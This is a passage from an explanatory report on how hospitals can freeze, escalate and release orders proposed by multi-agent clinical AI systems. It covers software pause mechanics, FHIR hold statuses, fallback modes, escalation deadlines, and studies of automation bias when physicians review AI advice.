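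4. A log records the inputs at each step, headings from the model's reasoning, the matched rules, the times and the clinician's acknowledgement.

This is more than a notification, because the model is no longer allowed to continue. An investigator can also use the log to work out how long the case waited. But the main article doesn't specify several things a hospital would have to decide before using the system.

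The text sets no time limit for the acknowledgement and names no second clinician. It also leaves unclear whether the model may resume once a physician confirms receiving the card, or whether the physician keeps the case until the end. In the first case, a tap on a phone could restart the diagnosis before anyone has dealt with the danger. In the second, the model never resumes, so no rule for resuming is needed.

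The article also gives no procedure for work already under way. DxDirector asks physicians to carry out tests, so a patient might be in the scanner when the red label appears. The result would go to a model that no longer interprets results, and the physician who took over might not know to expect it. The card should therefore list every outstanding test and order.

A new danger can also appear during the halt. Suppose a physician takes over because of high potassium, and an hour later a blood count suggests that the patient is bleeding. The article doesn't make clear whether the supervisor keeps checking new results while the model is inactive. The supervisor should keep checking, since detecting danger is a separate job from planning the diagnosis. The published tests don't settle these points because they measured how well the supervisor recognised danger, not what happened afterwards.

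### Why stopping everything can be unsafe

DxDirector can stop planning without interrupting treatment, because its rules don't allow it to start a prescription on its own. Software that already controls a treatment may not be able to stop without interrupting it.

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. If the sensor fails, the pump can no longer calculate what the patient needs. But people with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so going without it for hours can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. These pumps therefore typically return to a preset background rate and alert the patient that automatic control has ended.

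Engineers call a preset condition like this a fallback mode. The pump is an example of physiologic closed-loop control, in which a device measures something in the body and adjusts its own output to keep the measurement near a target. Lenz explains in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that the patient becomes part of the control system, which can make clinicians less involved in responding to changes and create new risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers on the design, testing and labelling of these devices in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023).

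Less involvement also makes it harder for clinicians to take over. A nurse who has let a device adjust an infusion all night may have to step in when the patient is least stable, without having followed the last few hours of changes. A device that hands over control should show its recent settings along with the alarm.

No single fallback suits every treatment.

| Fallback | Where it may be suitable | When it becomes dangerous |
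|---|---|---|
| Stop the treatment | A potassium infusion when the patient's potassium is high | The patient can't go without the treatment |
| Return to a preset dose | An insulin pump that has lost its sensor | The preset dose doesn't suit the patient today |
| Keep the current setting | A ventilator, while staff come to the bedside | The patient's condition changes |
| Switch to manual control | An infusion with a nurse present | Nobody is available to adjust it |

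Some insulin pumps pause insulin when glucose is low and restart it after a limited time even if nobody responds, because going without insulin becomes more dangerous the longer the pause lasts. An order for an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin should instead stay paused for as long as nobody responds, because the software stopped it because of a specific risk of serious bleeding.

The same distinction applies when agents manage long-term drugs. If an agent proposes a lower dose of an epilepsy drug and the system freezes the proposal, the patient should usually stay on the old dose, because stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures. The hospital has to make sure freezing the proposal doesn't also block the next refill.

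Freezing the software can leave a patient on a dangerous treatment. If the 71-year-old's INR came back at 9, when the usual target on warfarin is between 2 and 3, her current dose would be unsafe. The tablets are in her kitchen, and she will take one this evening unless somebody phones her, so reaching a safe state requires a phone call as well as a software freeze.

A hospital should therefore write down a fallback for each type of automated action before launch. A pump needs only a few fallbacks because it controls one variable, but a set of agents that handles prescriptions, tests and messages needs many more, and some of those will require a person to act.

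### How software pauses and restarts

Developers usually build the pause with an agent framework, a software library for connecting agents and controlling the order in which they work. In one such framework, LangGraph, each step of a workflow is carried out by a piece of code called a node. When a node calls the "interrupt" function, LangGraph saves the workflow's data and suspends the workflow until somebody sends a reply, according to documentation from its maker, LangChain.

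An identifier links the physician's reply to the saved data. If the reply arrives with a new identifier, the framework starts a new, empty workflow, and the patient's order stays frozen. The data should be saved in a database rather than in working memory, where a server restart could erase the frozen case.

*Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues, 2025) describes a LangGraph system in which seven specialist agents look for warning signs of dangerous headaches. The saved data include the patient's note, each agent's output, and lists of which agents have and haven't finished. The lists were useful because the orchestrator sometimes selected an agent but didn't call it, especially with smaller language models. A separate function finds and runs the missed agents.

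The same system isolates errors so that one agent's failure doesn't interrupt the others. This is reasonable for a test on 90 written cases, but a prescribing system needs an exception. If the medication agent has crashed, the lack of an objection isn't evidence that the order is safe, so the order should stay frozen until that agent or a pharmacist has checked it.

### Preventing an action from running twice

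After a reply, LangGraph reruns the whole node from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it paused, so anything the node did before the pause happens again. If a node sends the 71-year-old's warfarin refill and then pauses to ask the physician about the antibiotic, it will send the refill again when the physician answers.

LangChain recommends placing such actions after the pause or in a separate node. Where that isn't possible, the action should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. For a prescription, the system could give each order a unique number, and the pharmacy's software could ignore a second order with the same number. This also helps when the action comes after the pause. If the server fails after sending an antibiotic order but before recording that it did, a retry could send the order twice.

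The problem gets worse if a developer puts a question in a loop inside one node, because every reply makes the node repeat all the earlier rounds. The first reply repeats one round and the second repeats two, so after four replies the node has repeated ten rounds (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). If each round pages a pharmacist, the pharmacist receives ten extra pages about the same patient.

A more serious error can occur when one node contains two questions. LangGraph matches replies to questions by position, so the first saved reply goes to the first question the code reaches. Suppose a node contains the question "May we continue without an INR?", which appears only if the INR is missing, followed by "Release the antibiotic?" The physician answers yes to the first question. The INR arrives before the node restarts, so the code skips that question and applies the saved "yes" to the release question. The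 antibiotic goes to the pharmacy although nobody approved it. For this reason, LangChain warns developers not to skip questions conditionally, but a programmer who hasn't read the warning could easily do so.

The pause can also fail silently. LangGraph suspends a workflow by raising an exception, the signal programs use to report an error. Programmers often write general error handlers to keep one fault from crashing the whole system. If such a handler surrounds the pause, it catches the exception and the workflow continues. This would cause a missed stop even though the trigger had worked.

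These failures are a good reason to enforce the freeze in more than one place. The software that sends orders to the pharmacy could refuse any high-risk order that has no matching release from a clinician, whatever the agents' code does. LangChain describes a similar arrangement for approvals made in an external system. The reply to the paused workflow means only that the person has returned, and the workflow looks up the decision there. A changed request is treated as new and needs its own approval. A hospital should test both barriers by triggering freezes, including some during a server restart.

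### Showing the hold in the patient's record

Pharmacists and nurses don't look inside an agent framework, so the patient's record must also show the freeze. Many hospitals exchange records using FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format published by the standards organisation HL7. A FHIR task represents an activity, such as filling a prescription, and tracks its progress.

HL7's *Resource Task* allows systems to suspend a task at any point before it ends, and the task normally resumes in the state it was in before the suspension. A suspended task has the status "on-hold", which HL7 defines as work that has started but paused. Medication orders have a separate "on-hold" status. According to HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2023), it means that the actions the order implies should stop temporarily, and that the order might or might not resume.

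The freeze should put both the medication order and the pharmacy's task on hold. If the system holds only the task, the order may still appear active to a nurse or another pharmacy, and if it holds only the order, the task may remain in the pharmacy's queue. HL7's FHIR standard also has codes for tasks that ask another system to act on a record, including suspend, resume, replace and abort.

A hold without a reason isn't much help to the person who finds it. HL7's FHIR standard includes reasons for holding a medication, such as an upcoming operation or waiting for an incompatible earlier drug to leave the body. FHIR's general task format makes the reason optional, but HL7's *Physical Activity Implementation Guide* requires one whenever a task is on hold. A hospital could adopt the same rule for its agents, so that the pharmacist sees "possible interaction with warfarin" instead of an unexplained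 delay.

Under the standard, suspending a task also suspends all its subtasks, and resuming it resumes them all. If the antibiotic, the message to the patient and a change to a heart drug all belonged to one treatment plan, resuming the plan could also resume the heart drug change, even if another physician had held it for a different reason. The standard also returns a resumed task to its earlier state, which is unsafe if the patient's condition has changed in the meantime.

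FHIR describes the hold but doesn't enforce it. HL7 expects the server or other software to monitor tasks and take the appropriate action. If the pharmacy's system ignores the "on-hold" status, a pharmacist could still dispense the drug.

### Undoing what has already happened

A freeze affects only actions that haven't happened yet. Actions already taken may need compensation, which is a new action that counteracts their effects. For example, a shop that has charged a customer twice compensates by sending a refund. Compensation is harder in medicine because a tablet can't be taken back once the patient has swallowed it.

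What remains possible depends on how far the order has gone.

| Progress of the order | How staff can limit the harm |
|---|---|
| Sent to the pharmacy | Ask the pharmacy to cancel it and wait for confirmation |
| Prepared but not collected | Phone the pharmacy and have staff set the package aside |
| Collected but not taken | Phone the patient |
| Taken | Test and monitor the patient, and treat any harm |

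A cancellation message is only a request, which another organisation has to carry out. In a draft HL7 format, for example, it is a task with the code "abort". The request may fail because the pharmacy has closed or the patient has already collected the drug. The agent should therefore log the order as "cancellation requested" until the pharmacy confirms the cancellation.

Compensation can also do harm, because an agent that automatically cancelled every recent order for a patient whose workflow is frozen might withdraw a drug she needs. Baydili and colleagues list error recovery among the needs that grow as agents coordinate several steps. In this setting, recovery is itself a clinical decision, so the system can list the affected orders and prepare the cancellation, but a physician or pharmacist should decide whether to send it.

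### One evening, from freeze to release

The 71-year-old's case shows how these rules fit together. Her record contains an eGFR of 52 from last month. eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and it is usually above 90 in a healthy young adult. The times and results below are invented.

| Time | What happens | State of the antibiotic order |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | A refill agent sends her usual warfarin prescription to the pharmacy | Not yet proposed |
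| 18:00 | The medication agent objects to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Frozen |
| 18:10 | The physician on call accepts the case | Under review |
| 18:25 | The physician chooses nitrofurantoin instead | Modified |
| 18:26 | Today's blood test shows an eGFR of 28 | Frozen again |
| 18:45 | The physician approves a newly calculated proposal | Released and sent |

The freeze at 18:00 covers the antibiotic and the message telling her to collect it. Her urine culture and blood tests continue. If the system had frozen everything, the kidney result might not have arrived that evening.

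The patient's warfarin refill had already gone out and was probably correct, because she needs the drug and the danger came from combining it with the proposed antibiotic. Cancelling the refill could do more harm than leaving it alone. The physician should still review it, because the infection itself can affect her INR and she may need an earlier test or a different dose.

The physician's choice of nitrofurantoin was reasonable at 18:25. The drug treats bladder infections, has little effect on warfarin and is often acceptable at an eGFR of 52. A minute later, the choice was wrong because the eGFR was now 28. Doctors generally avoid nitrofurantoin at that level because too little of the drug reaches the urine and more of it stays in the body.

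Before sending an order, the system therefore has to compare the current facts with those behind the decision. It can store a version number for every fact the order depends on, so that the physician's approval applies to that drug, that dose and those versions. If a relevant fact has changed, the system blocks the order and shows the physician what changed. LangChain similarly advises rereading external information after a long pause, before taking any action that changes something.

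The agents have to run again with the new eGFR of 28, because their earlier proposal was based on an eGFR of 52. The drop may also mean that her kidneys are failing quickly, which is a reason to examine her and not just change the drug or its dose.

The list of relevant facts has to be fairly short. Suppose each item changes about once every 24 hours, at random and independently of the others. With five items and a 30-minute review, the expected number of changes is 5 × 0.5/24, or about 0.10, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.10), or roughly 10%. With 40 items, the chance would be 57%, and the physician would have to reconsider most orders because of details such as a new weight. The list for the antibiotic might contain kidney function, potassium, INR, allergies and current medications.

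With the same five items and a six-hour wait, the chance of at least one change is 71%. If a proposal has been in the queue overnight, the system should recompute it before anyone reviews it, so that the physician doesn't spend time on an outdated order.

### Who may release an order

Stopping should be easier than restarting. A nurse, a pharmacist, the patient or any agent responsible for a particular danger can freeze an order. Only someone who is allowed to prescribe that drug and can see the patient's record can release it. For a freeze on the whole service, the hospital should name a person who can confirm that the fault is gone, because a physician treating one patient can't judge that.

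The agents that proposed the order shouldn't be able to release it. They can withdraw it or propose something else, which goes through the checks as a new order.

The software also has to verify who is answering. In LangChain's basic example, the value "True" approves the action. Developers can make the framework check the form of a reply, such as whether it includes a note, but someone other than a physician could still send a correctly formed reply. The hospital's login system has to confirm that the sender is a physician, and the log should store the physician's name with the decision.

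In the current version of FHIR, a device may request a task, but the task's owner, who is responsible for managing it, must be a person, a care team or an organisation. The ballot version of HL7's *Resource Task* would also let records name a device as a task's performer, but still not as its owner. For a frozen order, a named physician is a better owner than a team, because each member of a team may assume that someone else is handling it.

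### What happens if nobody answers

A paused LangGraph workflow waits indefinitely. DxDirector also waits for an acknowledgement, and the main article mentions no time limit. Waiting prevents the software from acting alone, but it can delay treatment. A suspended workflow runs no code, so it can't track how long it has waited, and a separate program has to look for overdue cases and call the next clinician. FHIR task histories can help monitoring software find stuck tasks and measure how long they have waited.

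The deadline should come from the patient's needs. If the 71-year-old should take her first dose by 22:00 and the pharmacy needs an hour, someone has to decide by 21:00. If the freeze starts at 18:00, the first physician might have until 18:30 to accept the case and a second physician until 19:00, after which the system calls the senior doctor on duty. This leaves up to two hours for the decision and any new results. With a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L, the same steps would have to take minutes, and calling several people at once would be safer.

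Adding clinicians to the call list helps only if they don't all miss the call for the same reason. If three clinicians each independently miss 20% of calls, all three miss the call in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). But if the paging system is down 5% of the time, at least 5% of cases go unanswered however many people are on the list. The second attempt should therefore use a different route, such as a phone call from the hospital's switchboard.

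When the case moves to a second clinician, the right to release it must pass to that clinician too. Otherwise, the first physician might return at 19:05 and release the original antibiotic while the second is ordering a different one. The system should accept a decision only from the current owner and tell the first physician that the second now has the case.

The hospital still needs a default for the rare case in which nobody answers. MPD2-Router falls back on the software's answer, which is too dangerous for this order. Leaving the order frozen is better, but only if someone also phones the patient, asks about fever or confusion, and tells her where to get urgent care.

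Physicians could also approve a substitute in advance, such as one dose of a particular antibiotic for patients on warfarin who can't reach a doctor that evening. The software would then carry out the physicians' decision. The approval would need strict conditions, including a recent kidney test. If the hospital had approved nitrofurantoin for anyone with an eGFR above 45, last month's result of 52 would have allowed the drug, but today's result of 28 would not.

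## What should the physician be shown, and does the handover improve decisions?

The physician who accepts the 71-year-old's case at 18:10 has a deadline and the authority to decide, but hasn't yet seen the facts. A physician who doesn't know about the warfarin could release the antibiotic as easily as an agent that missed the warfarin. Escalation helps this patient only if the physician decides better than the system would have, and by enough to justify the wait.

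In the earlier calculation, reviewing an order with a 10% chance of being wrong prevented 14 points of harm and imposed a burden of 4 points when a physician was nearby. That assumed physicians err on 3% of such orders. If a poor handover raises their error rate to 9%, the review prevents only 2 points of harm, which is less than the burden, even though the trigger works equally well.

### Does a physician decide better than the software?

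Two trials offer little evidence that adding a physician improves on the AI's average performance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 and others only to conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. GPT-4 is now several generations old. But in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, physicians working with AI did better than those with conventional resources and still showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

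Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go further in JAMA, arguing that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, people who step in to correct it will probably make it worse (quoted in Medical Economics). EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine also needs human judgement and intuition. A more direct reply is that a stop sends physicians the cases in which the software is most likely to be wrong, and a physician who is worse on average may still be better on those.

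One study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), reports counts detailed enough to separate physicians' decisions by whether the AI was right. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own.

| AI's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right afterwards |
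|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The AI alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, more often than the physicians were even after seeing its answer. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' initial answer was right about half the time, but they abandoned 17 of those 48 right answers after seeing the AI's. Physicians can therefore correct the AI's errors, but the way the system presents its answer can remove much of that benefit.

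### What the handover should contain

A physician needs more than good information. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions from a commentary by van de Sande and colleagues: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The physician also needs clinical competence. A surgeon covering the ward at night may meet all four conditions and still not know how strongly a particular antibiotic affects warfarin, so the handover should make it easy to reach a pharmacist.

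The table shows what the physician might receive for this patient. The INR value and its date are invented.

| Item | Example at 18:10 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision needed | Which antibiotic, if any, should she start by 22:00? | The physician only approves or rejects the draft |
| Reason for the stop | The proposed drug interacts with warfarin | The physician checks the diagnosis and misses the interaction |
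| Facts, with source and date | eGFR 52, hospital laboratory, last month; INR 2.4, nine days ago | An old result looks current |
| What is unknown | Today's kidney and potassium results; whether she has a fever | A gap looks like a normal finding |
| Each agent's first position | One proposes the drug, one objects, one rates the case routine | A summary hides the objection |
| Actions held, running and done | Antibiotic held; blood tests running; warfarin refill sent at 17:40 | The physician duplicates an order or misses a result |
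| Time limit | The pharmacy needs a decision by 21:00 | The case waits behind less urgent work |

The physician should see each agent's reasons rather than a vote count. Reporting that "two of three agents raised no objection" would be accurate here, but it would make the only relevant warning look like an outlier.

The handover should present sources carefully because they make wrong advice more convincing. When the AI in Chanda and colleagues' study was wrong and a physician judged that none of its citations supported the answer, the physician kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, that fell to 8 of 23. Citations were still useful, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. For the 71-year-old, the infection agent might accurately cite a guideline that recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole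 for urinary infections but doesn't cover patients on warfarin. The handover should therefore put her medication list beside the guideline and link each fact to the original entry in her record instead of to an agent's summary.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, interviewed ten outpatient physicians before designing a screen for reviewing an AI's consultations. The physicians preferred the SOAP note, a standard format that separates what the patient reports, what staff have measured, the assessment and the plan. They also wanted the full transcript and the ability to edit. A SOAP note has no set place for why the workflow stopped or which actions are already under way, so a system that freezes orders would have to add them. What physicians ask for in interviews may also differ from what helps them decide well.

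### What happens when the system says only that it defers?

In the simplest handover, the AI gives no recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Simulations of deferral usually assume that the clinician then decides as if no AI were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

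The clinicians read written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. Every clinician first handled three cases without AI. For the next six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for all three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except where the model was likely to mislead them. There, a message saying that the model "defers to you" replaced the score. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so the results show how clinicians react to a deferral, not how well a system chooses when to defer.

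The table covers only the conditions that the model mostly got wrong. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

| Measure | No AI | Wrong score shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Diagnoses correct | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
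| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed wrongly | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as the group that saw the wrong scores. Tang and Chen cite the study for the claim that deferral moves error rather than removing it. For treatment, the study supports the narrower claim that clinicians undertreated more often after a deferral than they had without AI. The evidence on diagnosis is weaker. The rise in missed conditions from 39% to 46% wasn't marked as significant, and diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome chosen in advance, was almost back to its starting level.

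Tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison, because the "no AI" figures come from the same clinicians' first three cases and no separate group worked without AI throughout. Where the model was right, clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases than in the first three (11% against 15%). This makes tiredness a less likely explanation, although the model's correct scores could have masked its effect.

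Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Both explanations matter for a workflow with several agents when only some outputs reach the physician. If the handover shows the infection agent's assessment and leaves kidney function blank, the physician may assume that the patient's kidneys are fine. "Kidney function tonight: unknown, result expected by 18:30" would be safer than a blank or a general message that the system defers.

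Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians handle deferrals. After a deferral, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because the study was too small to compare subgroups formally. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so something other than experience may explain the difference.

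### How physicians respond to wrong advice

Showing the agents' recommendation carries the opposite risk, that physicians may follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Many physicians followed the AI output even though they had been trained to evaluate it critically and were free to ignore it.

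In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience reduced the effect of wrong AI suggestions but didn't remove it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A hospital that sends stopped cases to the most junior doctor on duty is probably choosing the reader most influenced by wrong suggestions.

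Other studies found much less harm. In a crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, and the researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong answer, or about one for every ten wrong predictions. The rate per wrong prediction matters more when a workflow stops and hands over to a physician, because the AI is wrong far more often in escalated cases than in routine ones. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who hadn't. This is evidence that physicians didn't copy the assessments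 wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

Warnings about particular answers may reduce the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than errors that all the models share, and a green light on a shared error might lead the physician to check even less.

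### Should the physician see the recommendation first?

There are good reasons to show the proposal at once. The physician has to know which order is waiting, and reading a proposal is quicker than starting from nothing. The proposal may also be right when the physician would have been wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians corrected 110 of their 215 initial errors after seeing the AI's answer. But a physician who has read "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole" may look for reasons to accept it, and then the second opinion is no longer independent.

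The counts from that study give a rough idea of when advice does more harm than good. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 16 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 18 when it was wrong, so the effects cancel out when the AI is wrong in about 47% of cases. Among the 50 riskiest of the 1,000 invented orders used earlier to compare thresholds, 42% were wrong, so advice would barely help. Among the 200 riskiest, 18% were wrong, so advice would clearly help. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and uses results from multiple-choice questions about skin disease, so a hospital would need its own figures. But it suggests that the case for showing the recommendation first gets weaker as the trigger becomes more selective.

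A compromise is to show the facts and the question first, ask the physician for a provisional choice, and then reveal what each agent proposed. For this patient, the physician would see the infection, the warfarin and the kidney results, and enter a choice of antibiotic. If that choice matched the frozen order, the system would show the medication agent's objection before the physician could release anything. This takes perhaps a minute, which is too long to wait when potassium is 6.8 mmol/L. In that case, the system should show the danger and the proposed treatment together.

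Having physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's doesn't fully protect them from being misled. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and they still abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources. Asking for a provisional choice is worthwhile mainly because it takes little effort and records the physician's initial view, so the hospital can measure how often the agents lead physicians to change a right answer to a wrong one.

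### Deferring with or without guidance

A system could also learn when its advice helps. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option to the usual two. Its routing model lets the AI answer alone, sends the case to a human without advice, or sends it with the AI's reading.

One study used 324 chest X-rays, which radiologists had read both with and without AI help, to test a system that could answer alone, defer to a radiologist without advice, or defer with advice. The AI alone, the radiologists alone and the radiologists with AI help were each right about 92% of the time. The system reached 97.5% accuracy while deferring 38.2% of cases, making about two-thirds fewer errors than the best of those three. A version that could only answer alone or defer without advice stayed at 92.0%. The gain came from the routing model learning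 which findings radiologists read more accurately with AI help.

A version given only the name of the finding in question, such as fluid around the lungs, and not the image, matched the best result of 97.5%. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital may need only a table listing which kinds of question should reach the physician with advice attached. Such a table would be easy to audit, but it would treat all patients with the same question alike, including the unusual patients whom stopping the workflow is meant to protect.

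Sun and colleagues tested the router on existing readings rather than having it send cases to radiologists. Because different radiologists had read different images, they pooled the readings into one combined expert. Accuracy reached 98.8% and 96.9% on two larger datasets, but the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the AI-guided readings for those datasets. The method therefore assumes that people will read a deferred case as they would any other, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues found to be false.

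### Reviewing an AI's consultation afterwards

Vedadi and colleagues tested human review on whole consultations. Their system, guardrailed AMIE from Google, questions a patient by text chat but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or individual advice. A second agent checks each message for such advice before it goes out. The system then writes a SOAP note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later edits both and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

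Patient actors played 60 scenarios with the AI and with two comparison groups working under the same restrictions. One group was early-career physicians, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The AI ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has since been superseded. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed and edited the results without knowing who had done each consultation. Independent physicians then rated the work before and after the edits.

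The AI named the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing its work took about 60% of the time that full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study. Across the AI's 60 scenarios, the reviewers' edits improved diagnostic quality in four, reduced it in 13 and left it about the same in 43. The reviewers improved 12 of the early-career physicians' cases, which fits the general rule that a second reader helps more when the first one is weaker.

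Despite this result, review of frozen orders may still be useful. The physicians reviewed every consultation, most of which were already good, whereas a trigger would select the doubtful ones. Their edits also made improvements that a diagnostic score doesn't capture, such as adding a referral to more urgent care or removing invented details. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, since it doesn't reproduce existing practice. But the reviewers read the notes and said that 40% of sections needed edits that were likely to matter clinically, yet often made the diagnosis no better, so a hospital can't treat the number of edits as evidence that its review is working.

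### Is the human in the loop only symbolic?

A June 2026 Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues makes a broader criticism. Its summary, reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), describes human oversight of medical AI "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Clinicians work under constraints that leave them little chance to question an output, and a single reviewer may not notice harms that fall on particular groups of patients. The second point is hard to dismiss, because a physician who sees one patient at a time can't detect a bias that appears only across hundreds of decisions.

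*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) adds that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an AI tool marks a thyroid nodule as suspicious when the doctor believes it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the result could lead to unnecessary care, but to override it the doctor must document and justify the decision and accept the risk of being wrong. A release screen can create the same imbalance. If approving the antibiotic takes one click and cancelling it requires a written explanation, tired physicians will approve more often. Both choices should require the same short reason.

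One way to answer the criticism that physician oversight is symbolic is to have physicians make a provisional choice before they see the agents' advice. Another is to limit caseload. If a careful review takes six minutes and a physician has 30 minutes in each hour for reviews, the physician can handle five an hour. The sixth case should go to someone else, and if nobody else is available, the hospital should automate fewer kinds of order. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that oversight that depends on constant human availability is unrealistic in many poorer countries. Where no physician can respond, including one in the design makes the system look safer but doesn't change what happens to patients.

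Hospitals can also test their reviewers by occasionally inserting fictional cases with a known error, which the pharmacy's software would have to block even if a physician approved them. The tests should also include sound orders with mistaken objections, or physicians would learn that rejecting everything is safe. Measuring performance reliably takes a fairly large number of cases. A physician who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. With 180 caught out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%, so it makes more sense to judge the review process as a whole than each physician. The automation bias trials show that planted errors can reveal overreliance, but they didn't test whether regular planted errors keep physicians alert. Reviewing test cases also takes time away from real ones.

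The hospital can combine these results with the records Poursoltan and colleagues recommend collecting, including edits, overrides, acceptances and workload. If physicians release almost everything during busy hours but question much more during quiet ones, the problem is probably a lack of time.

### Could a nurse review first?

Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, propose that advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, should be the first to review much of what AI produces in primary care. They call finding errors in fluent text a "verification tax" and argue that it falls on physicians by default. Nurses would check messages to patients, draft notes and low-risk, protocol-based triage, and would escalate any case that falls outside the protocol or shows a warning sign. Physicians would still make decisions about diagnosis, and any change of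 medication would need an authorised prescriber. In the paper's table, only a physician can authorise orders and prescriptions.

The 71-year-old's antibiotic would therefore still go to the physician, but a nurse could gather much of the information the physician needs to decide well. The nurse could phone her, ask about fever and confusion, confirm that she still takes warfarin and find out whether she has started anything that isn't in the record. This should happen at the same time as the call to the physician, because waiting for the nurse to finish would add a second wait to a case with a deadline.

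Miura and colleagues offer an opinion without patient data. They acknowledge that their plan could simply move unpaid checking from physicians to nurses unless the hospital sets aside time for it. They also expect models and workflows to change, so someone would have to keep auditing which cases nurses escalate.

The experiments give only indirect evidence about whether nurses would review well. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians on many measures, perhaps because they had practiced longer and were more used to this kind of restricted intake. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong AI scores lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but only 14 of the 259 participants were nurse practitioners. A hospital that wants nurses to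 review first should test them on its own cases, with the same planted errors it uses for physicians.

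## What does stopping cost in delay?

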